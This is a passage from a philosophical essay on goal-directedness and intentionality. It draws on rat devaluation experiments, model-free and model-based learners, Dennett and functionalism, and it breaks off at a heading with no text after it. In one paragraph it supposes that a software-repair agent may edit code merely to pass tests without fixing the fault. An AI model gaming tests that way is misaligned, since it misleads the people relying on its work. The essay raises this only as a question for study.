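Bedau thinks that value, rather than mechanism, separates the marble from goal-directed systems. The marble's return to the bottom benefits nobody, whereas a woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs and the users of a steam engine benefit from the governor. If people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady, the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system, though it rolls exactly as before. Bedau adds that it may be enough for someone to intend or believe that the behaviour is of value, which would let a thermostat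 in an empty house count as goal-directed.

It is less clear that value is necessary for goal-directedness. Tugby recalls a case from a later paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a weapon turns out to pursue targets that its designers never intended. Such a weapon may benefit nobody, and nobody may have wanted it to behave as it does, but it would still be correct to say that it is pursuing the people it chases.

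One can also count the marble as goal-directed and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Braithwaite and Nagel already held. A marble outside its bowl does not return to it, so it copes with a much narrower range of circumstances than a homing missile does. The resulting ranking will not always match common sense. A marble in a deep bowl recovers from almost any push, while a thermostat with a weak boiler may lose control of the temperature on the first frosty night, so the marble could rank higher. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), which aims to measure goal-directedness before defining it, divides it into at least two partly independent components. A system could then score high on one and low on another, which would make a single ranking difficult.

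Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, also accept a broad sense of the term, but distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by whether a system has a model of the consequences of its possible actions. On this view, people can have goals but the weather cannot, and a thermostat would be closer to the weather because it only responds to the present temperature.

### Guidance by a larger field

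Babcock and McShea count even more things as goal-directed, including a rock falling down a well, though they consider the rock only minimally so. Their field theory takes persistence and plasticity as the signs of goal-directedness and explains what makes them possible. On this theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it. Because the field surrounds the thing, it can still direct the thing after it has gone astray.

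Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle that must get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle keeps a straight course over stones and through grass by following the polarised light in the sky, and it can still steer by the light if a stone knocks it sideways. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea agree that the beetle needs eyes, nerves and muscles, but these contain no fresh information about which way to go. The explanation doesn't require a mental state either, since the light can guide the beetle without having one.

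A falling rock is harder to accept as goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel's reminder that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because each was moving to its natural place. They changed their minds because physics improved. Nagel took this as a reason to doubt that the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. Babcock and McShea would again classify the rock as goal-directed, with gravity as the field.

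Babcock and McShea do not conclude that the rock is an agent. A strong current might carry a swimmer out to sea while she struggles to get back. Her movement away from the shore is goal-directed according to field theory, because the current directs it, but it is not something she does. Another swimmer heads out to sea to escape some noisy children. Babcock and McShea suppose that his wish for quiet is a large pattern of activity in his brain, and that it directs smaller centres within it that control his muscles. Here the field and what it guides are both inside the swimmer, so he is directing himself.

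Agents are therefore only those goal-directed systems that contain fields that guide their own parts. A bacterium that swims towards food is an agent to some extent, because it controls the flagellum that drives it. The rock is not an agent, because it controls no part of itself. If this is right, a "goal-directed agent" has to meet two requirements, and persistence and plasticity are evidence only that it is goal-directed.

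Field theory becomes harder to apply when a machine stores its own goal. The conference abstract *Field goals* gives the example of an autonomous car guided by satellite signals to a point on its route. But the satellites broadcast the same signals to every car in the street, whether it is going to the airport or the hospital. The signals help each car work out where it is, and a destination stored in its memory determines where it goes. This ought to make the car partly self-directed. Under field theory, however, it does so only if the stored destination is a field that surrounds the wheels it directs, and it is hard to see how a few numbers in a computer could do that.

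### Missing goals and rival goals

Unachieved goals raise a different problem. A decoy may lure a missile away from an aircraft, and a salmon may swim towards a stream that has dried up. Both still have goals, but neither achieves its goal, and the salmon could not have done so by any route. Requiring negative feedback makes the salmon's case harder to explain, because a target that does not exist cannot send back signals.

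If the outcome never occurs, it is also unclear which outcome was the goal. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it would also fit the goal of catching a bird.

The usual reply is that if a mouse had come out, the cat would have gone after it, even if the mouse had dodged. But the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, which it was not waiting for. And a cat that is waiting for a mouse may still turn away when one appears, because its owner offers it salmon. Saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless an obstacle prevented it doesn't solve the problem, because no one can list every possible obstacle, and defining "obstacle" as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the statement trivially true.

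These examples depend on an animal that wants several things and can change its mind. The reply works better for a thermostat. Someone might say that its goal is to keep the room at 19 degrees, or to keep its own sensor at 19 degrees. Normally it does both, but if there is a warm lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. This shows that the thermostat was regulating the temperature of its sensor, even if its owner wanted it to regulate the temperature of the room.

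Biologists can distinguish between possible goals in the same way. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them fairly constant, although the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. The goal of a behaviour can therefore differ from its function, the benefit that explains why it evolved.

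A language-model agent that repairs software falls somewhere between the thermostat and the cat. If it edits the code until the tests pass, its goal may have been to repair the fault or to pass the tests. Giving it a test that it can pass without repairing anything would help show which. But the agent may respond differently if the task is worded differently, so one trial would show less than the lamp does.

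Okasha thinks it better to look for an inner state that represents the goal than to rely on behaviour. A system could compare this state with its actual state and act to reduce the difference. This would explain how the salmon can head for a stream that no longer exists. But Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally represent anything. One could describe the thermostat's dial setting, for example, as a representation of 19 degrees or simply as the position of a screw. Requiring a representation would also make the lower criterion depend on the higher one.

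In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose requirements for goal-directedness that a system can meet even when it fails to reach its goal. The system must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way and end it in a meaningful way. It may recognise success and move on, but it may also persist or abandon the attempt coherently. Someone who soon gives up on a jammed door can therefore meet these requirements. The fact that a marble never gives up does not make it more goal-directed on this account.

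### Three uses of "goal-directed"

Some disagreements about goals arise because people mean different things by the word. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. The debate over persistence and plasticity belongs to the first, which concerns processes that reliably reach an end point, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. In the study of animal minds, "goal-directed" means something close to goal-directed control. An insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed in the first sense but not in the animal-minds sense. A rat that finds its way out of a maze may be goal-directed in both, and psychologists can test this by seeing whether it still acts once the outcome has lost its value.

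The third context is evolutionary biology, where researchers often treat an organism as if it were a rational agent. They may say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. They mean that natural selection has favoured this behaviour. An engineer who says that a reinforcement learner "wants" reward may be speaking in much the same way, if they mean only that training has favoured moves that bring reward.

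Okasha suspects that the first sense does not pick out a natural kind, a class of things that belong together in nature. A biologist learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a tadpole becomes a frog. People may group such processes together only because each reminds them of someone pursuing an aim. But people are often neither plastic nor persistent, since they get bored and do something else.

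This is a good reason not to expect one mechanism behind all goal-directed behaviour, but it does not show that the pattern is imaginary. Clocks keep time whether they run on springs, falling weights or quartz crystals. Similarly, a thermostat really does return the room to 19 degrees after someone has opened the window.

Moving from the first sense to the second requires further evidence. *Portia* spiders make long detours round obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to study the ground before they set off, as if they were planning a route. But experiments that Okasha describes indicate that the spider follows a simple rule, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its view determines which way it moves at each moment. The detour reaches the prey whether the spider plans its route or follows this rule, and a person who only watched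 it would have no reason to suspect the rule.

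## Goal-directedness as a way of choosing actions

Psychologists can often tell whether an animal is following a rule or pursuing a goal by changing something that matters only if it is pursuing a goal. For example, they can make a food disgusting to a rat that has learned to work for it, or supply the food whether or not the rat works.

In this research, control of an action is goal-directed if the agent knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome at the moment of choice (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). In a 1998 paper that Misselhorn lists among her references, Balleine and Dickinson tested rats for both conditions.

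For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained what rats learn without appealing to either condition. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so a rat presses a lever because it is in the box where pressing has been rewarded. Edward Tolman thought that the rat learns that pressing produces food. The two theories lead to opposite predictions (Drummond and Niv, 2024). If Tolman is right, the rat should press less once it stops wanting the food, or once pressing stops producing it. If Thorndike is right, neither change should affect how much the rat presses until it has pressed the lever under the new conditions.

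### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for and a control group to dislike the free food. In experiments of this sort, rats learn to dislike a food because they are injected after eating it with lithium chloride, which makes them ill.

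When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. The control group had also acquired an aversion, and a later check showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever produced.

The lever delivered no food during this test, which psychologists call an extinction test. If it had, a rat could have learned to stop pressing by tasting the nasty pellets, even if it had not known beforehand what the lever would deliver.

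A rat may have to find out that it no longer likes a food before it works less to get it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then gave the rats lithium chloride, which made them ill. Half received it right after a session with the sugar water, and half received it six hours later, when it no longer put them off the drink. The next day, the rats that had fallen ill right after the session performed the second action less than the others, but performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar water again after their illness.

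Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action right next to the reward is partly influenced by a more reflex-like process, in which anything associated with the food loses its appeal, while an action further from the reward depends on the value the animal has learned to give the food by tasting it. Changes in hunger work in a similar way. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press a lever while hungry press less when full only after they have eaten the food in that state. The "current value" of an outcome is therefore the value the animal has learned to give it, which may be out of date.

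### Contingency degradation

The other test makes the action useless while leaving the food as attractive as before. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes it with two probabilities: p(O|A), the probability of the outcome if the animal acts, and p(O|noA), the probability if it does not. The experimenter raises p(O|noA) until it equals p(O|A). Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of water in any second in which it presses a lever. If it has the same chance in any second in which it doesn't press, pressing does not make water more likely, although water still follows some presses.

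A rat that presses constantly can spoil this test because it leaves few moments in which free water could arrive. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, dealt with this by setting both probabilities second by second, and trained 57 rats on different combinations. Balleine reports that rats and people are very sensitive to changes in these probabilities. If p(O|noA) rises above p(O|A), so that acting makes the outcome less likely, they should give up the action even faster.

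An animal can pass one test and fail the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* highlights a result from Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 paper. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, part of which deals with taste, became less sensitive to devaluation but still reacted normally when the action no longer affected whether food came. A follow-up, *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), found that such damage weakened the effect of devaluation only when no food arrived during the test. The rats had learned the actions normally but may have been unable to remember what the food was now worth. Either test alone would have led an experimenter to the wrong conclusion about these rats.

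### How actions become habits

A habit depends on the situation that triggers it, not on its consequences. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of people who flick a light switch as they enter a dark room and may keep doing so for days after the switch has broken.

Nelson describes how Adams produced habits in rats in 1982. Some rats earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others earned 500, and Adams then made half of each group averse to the food. In the extinction test, when the lever produced no food, the aversion reduced pressing in the 100-reward group but not in the 500-reward group. When the lever produced food again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less. The averse rats in the 500-reward group had learned to dislike the food, but this did not affect their pressing until the food arrived.

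Overtraining similarly makes rats less sensitive to changes in contingency. In an experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in 1998, which Nelson also describes, rats earned pellets by pressing two levers. The experimenters then delivered sugar water at random times, about every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever pressed that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

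Repetition is only part of the explanation. Adams found that rats that pressed a lever about 500 times for only 100 rewards were still sensitive to devaluation if they did so in two days, but not over ten. The reward schedule also matters. If the lever delivers food after a certain number of presses, a rat that presses faster gets more food. If it delivers food for the first press after a certain time, pressing faster makes little difference, and habits form sooner. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that when food depended on the number of presses, goal-directed control survived overtraining and even seemed to grow.

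Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, suggests that rats stop paying attention to what they are doing when the reward becomes predictable. When rats can press a lever throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses may be enough to form a habit. But in one of his experiments, the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and about half of the tones brought no food. After about 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less when the food was devalued. When every tone brought food, a habit formed. Bouton also found that moving a rat to a different box can restore goal-directed control, which means that a habit suppresses this control without erasing it.

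It is much harder to produce habits in people by overtraining them. In a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people who had spent three days practising pressing keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack they were full of, while people with one day's practice pressed less. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, including two with the same snack task. In one of the others, students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had 33 practice trials with each warning signal were no more likely to keep trying to avoid shocks to that wrist than students who had two.

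Some actions may look habitual only because the experiment failed to devalue their outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that someone who is full may still want to earn snacks to eat later. They used money instead, and told their 107 participants that one outcome would now cost them money. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most people stopped working for that outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. So a person who fails a devaluation test may be pursuing a goal that the experimenter wrongly believes is worthless to them.

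Goal-directed control is therefore a feature of particular actions at particular times. A rat can press a lever to get food one day and out of habit a few weeks later without dropping to a lower stage of agency. If goal-directed control is used to mark a stage, the test should be whether an agent is capable of it, and a single failure does not show that it isn't.

### Model-free and model-based learners

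Researchers in reinforcement learning have given both kinds of control a mathematical form. The habit-learning program in the maze, which only stores a value for each action, is a model-free learner, and the planning program is a model-based one. A model-based learner keeps what each action leads to separate from what the outcomes are worth. For a single choice, it calculates

Q(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × V(outcome)

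Here Q(a) is the expected value of action a, P(outcome | a) is the probability of an outcome if the learner takes that action, and V(outcome) is what the outcome is worth now. The sum covers every possible outcome.

Suppose action A yields food F with probability 0.8, and action B yields food G with probability 0.6. Both foods are worth 1, and getting nothing is worth 0. After enough training, both learners choose A. Then F goes bad and its value drops to 0.

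| Learner | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, before | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | A |
| Model-based, after | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | B |
| Model-free, before | 0.8 (stored) | 0.6 (stored) | A |
| Model-free, after | 0.8 (stored) | 0.6 (stored) | A |

The model-based learner switches to B without trying A again. The model-free learner has no record of why A was worth 0.8, so the news about F does not change A's stored value. That value falls only when the learner chooses A and gets no reward. If each trial moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward received, it falls from 0.8 to 0.72, 0.648 and then 0.583. After three trials it is below 0.6, so the model-free learner also switches to B, and someone who began watching at that point could not tell the two learners apart.

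The stored value would also fall in an extinction test, because no food arrives. Experimenters account for this in rats by comparing them with a control group that gets no food either. With an artificial learner, the experimenter can switch learning off during the test.

The formula also covers contingency degradation if doing nothing counts as one of the actions. Suppose F is still worth 1 but now arrives with probability 0.8 whether or not the learner does A. Doing nothing then also has a value of 0.8, so a learner that has found this out has no reason to make the effort of doing A.

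Model-based learning is more flexible than model-free learning, but it takes more computation. In most tasks, one action leads to further choices, so a learner with ten options at each step would have to consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain uses both methods because model-free learning is simple to compute and model-based learning makes better use of experience.

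Habits may not correspond exactly to model-free learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition instead of stored values. On those accounts, someone could form a habit of taking a certain route to work just by taking it often, even if it was never better than the alternatives.

Both learners can navigate a familiar maze equally well, but if Misselhorn's goal-directed agents need goal-directed control, only the model-based learner qualifies. The model-free learner would fall below her lowest level, although it works unsupervised and reliably finds the reward. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* avoids this result by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Behavioural goal-directedness is enough for a minimal degree, while a high degree requires goal-directed control.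 Dung argues that even habitual control shows preferences between states of the world, since the system learns which actions tend to bring about valuable states.

### What the tests show about a machine

A machine can pass a devaluation test without predicting anything. Suppose that during training F was sometimes bad, and a red light came on whenever it was. A model-free learner would then store two values for A, 0.8 when the light is off and 0 when it is on. When the light comes on during the test, the learner switches to B immediately, just as the model-based learner does, but it has only looked up a different number. A programmer could get the same result with a rule to choose B when the light is on.

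To rule this out, an experimenter has to devalue an outcome in a way that neither the training nor the programmer has prepared the machine for. It also helps to devalue G on other occasions, and to change which action leads to which food. A machine with a separate rule for each case will soon face a case its rules do not cover, while a machine that combines probabilities and values can deal with new combinations.

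A thermostat passes one test and fails the other. If someone turns the dial from 19 degrees down to 12, it immediately stops heating the room to 19, as if that temperature had lost its value. But if someone connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, it will leave the unit running as the room gets colder. Its switching does not depend on information about what switching on does, so it does not have goal-directed control, even though it shows persistence and plasticity in normal use.

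The chess program does better. If its programmers reversed its scores, so that being checkmated became the best result, it would start trying to lose on its next move. If they changed how the knight moves, it would also adapt at once, because it uses the rules to work out where each move leads. But it cannot discover either change by itself, whereas a rat can discover that a food now disgusts it or that a lever has stopped working. Dung would probably consider the program less of an agent for this reason, since he thinks that acting on the relation between means and ends contributes to agency only if the system has learned that relation. But goal-directed control as Dolan and Dayan define it requires only that the system's choices depend on such knowledge, wherever it comes from.

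Some systems plan only in part. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, in which a learner stores how often it can expect to reach each later state from its current state. The learner multiplies these predictions by the current values of the states, so it changes its choice of action as soon as a food goes bad. Because the early devaluation experiments changed only the value of the reward, the successor representation can explain their results as well as full planning can.

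A change of route can distinguish a learner that plans step by step from one that relies on a stored prediction. For example, the left corridor of a maze might lead to a hall and then to food F, and the right corridor to a second hall and then to a worse food, G. An experimenter swaps the foods and places the learner in each hall in turn, so that it sees what each hall now leads to without walking down either corridor. A learner that plans step by step can combine these facts and turn right the next time it starts from the beginning. A learner that relies on its stored prediction still expects the left corridor to end in F, and turns left. Its prediction is out of date, as a person's may be, but it still has goal-directed control because its choice depends on an outcome it predicts and on what that outcome is worth.

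Knowing how a system was trained is also not enough to tell how it chooses actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a neural network that learned through model-free training to push boxes onto targets. The network was not given a model of its environment, but the researchers found internal representations that it used to build a plan step by step and revise it, for instance by choosing a different target for a box. Yet this network might fail a devaluation test. If nothing in its input indicates the value of having a box on a target, an experimenter can't signal that the boxes no longer matter, and the network will presumably keep planning how to move them.

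Engineers can also turn planning into something like a habit. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) uses a slow planning system to train a faster model that acts without planning. The faster model generates a few possible actions, typically five, and a component called a critic picks the best. If an outcome lost its value, the critic would probably keep rating the old actions highest until someone retrained it. The two systems may act almost identically under normal conditions, so an experimenter would need a devaluation test to tell which one was choosing the actions.

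Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each model did the same piece of work twice, with prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. In one version, success would bring about an outcome the model preferred, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and in the other it would bring about something the model valued less. Judges who did not know the promised outcomes then compared the two pieces of work. The study found a gap between how much the models preferred an outcome and how well they worked for it.

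This looks like the behaviour of an overtrained rat, which keeps pressing the lever regardless of what the food is worth. But a model that already does its best on every task cannot do better when more is at stake. A model may also disregard the claim that a good translation will save lives, just as some of the people who kept pressing keys had not understood that the outcome would cost them money. The models also had no other action to switch to. A test closer to the one with rats would let a model choose between two tasks, then lower the value of one task's outcome.

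*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze experiment as part of a study of whether language models have states that function like good and bad feelings. After each move, the experimenters would shift the model's internal activity in a positive direction if the move reached gold and a negative direction if it reached mould. They would then stop making these shifts and see whether the model still headed for gold. Later they would swap the two directions, after which the model should seek mould and avoid gold.

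The experiment could show that a model learns from such signals, but a model-free learner would also change its choices after enough reversed trials. To test for goal-directed control, the experimenters would have to make gold unattractive outside the maze. They could then put the model back at the start and see whether it avoids the routes to gold before retrying any of them.

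## What intentionality adds to goal-directedness

A program that turns left in a maze because it predicts food at the end of the left corridor has an internal state that is about what lies there. A marble in a bowl has no such state. Definitions of AI agents often ignore this difference. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, point out that most definitions rely on autonomy and goal-directedness, and propose that even a minimal agent must act on beliefs and desires. Misselhorn requires beliefs and desires only at her second level. Applying either account requires knowing what makes a machine's internal state a belief and not just a reading.

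### Three marks of intentionality

A state with intentionality is about something beyond itself. O'Brien considers a bee that typically enters a certain state only when there is nectar nearby, so one can say that the state is about the nectar, which is outside the bee. But this kind of correlation is not enough for belief, since smoke is also a reliable sign of fire and has no beliefs about it.

Unlike a mere sign, a belief can be mistaken. Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, use the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of tree rings, which indicate a tree's age. If a drought prevents a ring from forming one year, the rings no longer match the tree's age, but the tree has made no mistake. But a forester who counts 80 rings and believes the tree is 80 years old is mistaken if it is 81.

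Desires fail differently from beliefs. If the forester wants the tree to reach 100 and a storm blows it down, her desire is unfulfilled but not false. Nye and Yoldas follow Anscombe in describing this as a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, while a desire moves its owner to make the world match it.

How a belief affects someone's actions also depends on how they represent the thing it is about. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, mention a suspected car thief called Jake, whom some people know only as T-Bone. Suppose Tom believes that Jake stole a car but does not know that Jake is T-Bone. He would never lend Jake his own car, but he might agree over the phone to lend it to T-Bone. What a fuel gauge shows does not depend on how the petrol is described. If the petrol in the tank is the last in the village, a gauge that shows how much is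 in the tank also shows how much is left in the village.

A language-model agent that repairs software might seem to have all three marks. It could have a state that is about a certain file, mistakenly believe that the file contains the fault, and search the file twice because it appears under two names. But this description already treats the agent as having beliefs about files, and people disagree about what justifies treating it that way.

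### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett holds that successful prediction justifies attributing beliefs and desires to a system. His intentional stance is a strategy of assuming that the system is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do what would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess program can predict, without knowing anything about its code, that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett counts any system for which this strategy works reliably as an intentional system, regardless of its internal workings.

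The obvious objection is that the strategy also works for a thermostat. One can say it wants the room to be at 19 degrees, believes the room is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. Dennett himself asked which principles could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer depends on the frame of reference used to judge the system.

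Dennett answers the objection, according to Nye and Yoldas, by arguing that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a "real pattern" in some systems' behaviour but not in a thermostat's. We can replace all such talk about a thermostat with the sentence "If the sensor is colder than the dial setting, the heating is on." We cannot do the same for a woman who wants to get to a funeral, because she may take the train, borrow a car if the trains are on strike, or ask her brother for a lift. A list of her possible movements would miss what they have in common. Her beliefs and desires can combine with many others to produce many kinds of behaviour, and we could not explain that behaviour nearly as well without mentioning them.

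Dung adopts a similar view of goals, though not of agency as a whole. On this view, a pocket calculator has no goals, because saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help predict what it will do. A chess program does have goals, and they are real because the pattern in its play exists whether or not anyone notices it.

Nye and Yoldas agree that a chess program's play may show a pattern of this kind, but they think the pattern is too narrow. A person can also use her idea of a piece, or of winning, outside chess, for instance when she moves a piece of furniture or tries to win an election. The program uses its states only to play chess. If an army used the program with the pieces standing for regiments, nothing inside the program would need to change, so it is hard to see what makes its states about bishops in particular.

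The intentional stance also overlooks differences in how systems produce their behaviour. If a table listed the program's reply to every possible position, a second program could play the same games just by looking up the replies. An opponent could predict both programs equally well by assuming that they wanted to win, but only the first compares possible moves. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs a criterion that refers to inner states.

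### Inner states with the right role

Functionalists hold that a state's role makes it a belief, but they disagree about how to specify that role, and therefore about which machines have beliefs. For example, they may disagree about whether a chess program that registers an attack on its queen believes this in the way a human player does.

Machine functionalism describes a mind with a table that lists, for each internal state and each input, what the system does and which state it enters next. Two systems share a mental state only if that state has the same place in the same table. A table for the human player would have to cover everything she might do if the fire alarm rang or her opponent fainted. The program's table covers only chess, so on this view the program may have states of its own but does not share her belief. The program also differs from the look-up program, which produces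 the same moves by passing through different states.

In analytic functionalism, common-sense psychology defines the role a state must play to count as a belief. People assume that an attack on the queen causes a player to believe that the queen is under attack, and that this belief leads her to move the queen if she wants to keep it, or to ignore the threat if she can checkmate first. The chess program's state has these causes and effects. But common-sense psychology also connects beliefs with seeing objects and moving one's body, and a program that receives and prints moves as text does neither. The program comes fairly close to having the belief, and would come closer if engineers gave it a camera and a mechanical arm.

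Psycho-functionalism instead takes the role from scientific psychology, and the program fits that role less well. Strong human players recognise familiar patterns and examine relatively few continuations, whereas a conventional chess program may examine millions. Even if the program always chose the same move as a grandmaster, its state would have a different role in producing that move.

Psycho-functionalism seems too strict for classifying artificial systems, because an intelligent alien might also lack beliefs by its standard. Analytic functionalism is more suitable, though many machines fill only part of the role it assigns to belief.

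Nye and Yoldas favour success semantics, a theory that J. T. Whyte developed and that specifies the role more exactly:

- **Representation:** a state represents that P if it tends to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if P were true.
- **Goal:** a state is a goal of bringing about O if it tends to combine with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those representations were accurate.

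For example, suppose Mary has a state that represents that there is a desk in her room. If she wants exactly one desk there, this state causes her to turn down a friend's offer of another. Turning it down achieves her goal if there really is a desk in the room.

These definitions are circular, since each refers to the other. Whyte therefore adds basic goals, which one can identify without knowing what the system represents. O is the object of a basic goal if getting O makes the goal go away and makes the system more likely to repeat what it did to get O. Someone with an urge to taste cherries loses it after eating some, and is more likely to go back to the same bowl next time. A punch in the stomach might also end the urge, but it would not make them more likely to seek another punch.

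On this theory, a system needs goals in order to represent anything, but it can have a basic goal without any representations. That would support Misselhorn's decision to place goal-directed agents below intentional ones.

### Whether belief needs language

Donald Davidson would have rejected all of these criteria for a system without a language. One of his arguments concerns a dog that barks up a tree because, as we would say, it believes that a squirrel is there. In Starzak and Newen's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

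1. What a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. To believe that a squirrel is in a tree, one must have beliefs about squirrels, such as that they are animals, and about trees.
2. These beliefs depend on further beliefs, so anyone who has one belief must have endlessly many, most of them true.
3. Dogs do not have endlessly many beliefs.
4. Dogs therefore have no beliefs.

The second premise is too strong. Starzak and Newen see no sharp line between a set of beliefs that is rich enough and one that is too poor, and they suggest instead measuring how belief-like an animal's states are.

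The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a weaker conclusion than Davidson. He allowed that animals might have beliefs, but thought we could never say what they were, because we do not share enough of their other beliefs. Starzak and Newen reply that no two people have exactly the same beliefs either, and rough descriptions of people's beliefs still explain what they do. In one of their examples, a boy comes home from his first day at school in tears, and his mother says he thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Her explanation works even if the boy does not know his teacher's name.

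Davidson also argued that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, and that only creatures who can interpret speech have this concept. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers this his strongest argument. She finds it unsound on all three readings of "concept of belief" that she tests, even the weakest, which requires only a conception of objective reality. *Animal Minds* also opposes "lingualism", its term for the claim that beliefs, desires and intentions require a public language.

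If Davidson's argument were sound, Misselhorn's second and third levels would be the same, because no one could have beliefs without being able to have beliefs about beliefs. Language models would also be better candidates for having beliefs than dogs. A language model can at least produce sensible sentences about what someone falsely believes, although Davidson would have asked whether it really interprets anyone's words.

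### What a belief has to do

Starzak and Newen look for a minimal kind of belief that doesn't require language. They begin with a case that doesn't qualify. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid. Once we know that an ant has detected the smell, we can more or less predict what it will do next.

A belief alone does not allow such a prediction. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the same point about animals. We can infer what an animal wants from what it does only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. One episode is therefore never enough, so *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) insists on studying whole classes of situations.

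Learning is not enough for belief either. When a predator comes near its nest, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. It can learn that a particular person is harmless and stop performing for them. But when it recognises a predator near its nest, it can only perform the same display. Learning changes what triggers the behaviour without giving the bird any new use for the information. Starzak and Newen use the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu representation" for a state like this, which represents the world to an animal and directs its behaviour at the same time.

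In the version that Dung adopts, their account of belief has three conditions:

- The state carries information, is largely separate from the system's motives, and can combine with different motives and with other information.
- It has some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
- The system notices new information, groups it with other information about the same object or kind of situation, and adjusts the state in light of evidence.

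Scrub jays, which hide food, do well by this standard. *What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020) describes how hungry jays first look for the worms they have hidden, which they prefer to peanuts. After enough time has passed for the worms to spoil, they go to the peanuts instead. They seem to combine information about where each food is and whether it is still edible.

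Intentionality comes in degrees, even within one animal. A vervet monkey's representation of an eagle is closely tied to one way of fleeing, but the monkey can use what it knows about other monkeys' relationships for many purposes.

The same conditions distinguish between artificial systems. A thermostat uses its reading only to switch the heating on or off. A model-free learner's stored value for turning left resembles a pushmi-pullyu representation, because it combines what is down the corridor with how good it would be to get there. A model-based learner represents the two separately, and Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future systems of this kind fully meet the conditions. The chess program has separate and well-structured information about the board, but it never has to weigh evidence about where the pieces are.

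### Acting for a reason

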